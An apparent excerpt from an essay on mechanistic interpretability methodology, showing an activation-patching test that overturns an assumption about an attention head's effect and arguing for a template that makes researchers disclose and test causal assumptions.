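| Assumption to test | The head's effect doesn't depend on the other components. |
| Test | Restore the head's clean value in a corrupted run. The effect should again be about 0.29. |
| Result | The effect is 2.58, so the assumption is false. |
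| Revised claim | The head has a small effect when the rest of the model is working normally and a large one when the other components have corrupted values. |

The revised claim is more complex, but the evidence supports it, and it no longer treats 0.29 as the head's natural contribution. The assumption about hidden pathways remains untested. Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges could test it, though this could miss unusual combinations of individually normal values.

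One objection to disclosure is that researchers might copy the same list of assumptions into every paper, test whichever is easiest, and make the same claims as before. Good statistical advice can also be followed by habit. Dorn notes that researchers who trim typically drop probabilities below 0.1, the threshold at which Ma and colleagues saw coverage fall to 34%. The rule has a sound justification as a way to make one kind of estimate more precise, but it doesn't protect every method that people combine it with.

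A template can't prevent an empty exercise, but its test row makes one easier to spot, because the researcher has to write down a result that would count against the claim before running the test. "We assume that there are no hidden pathways" is easy to write, but a researcher who predicts an effect of 0.29 and finds 2.58 has to revise the claim. Readers can also ask why the researcher tested that assumption rather than a more doubtful one.

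Disclosure also takes time, and full testing would be excessive for exploratory work, where a researcher may ablate thousands of components just to decide which to study. It seems reasonable to require the template only for a paper's main causal claims. Even then, some assumptions will have no good test, and the paper should report those as untested.
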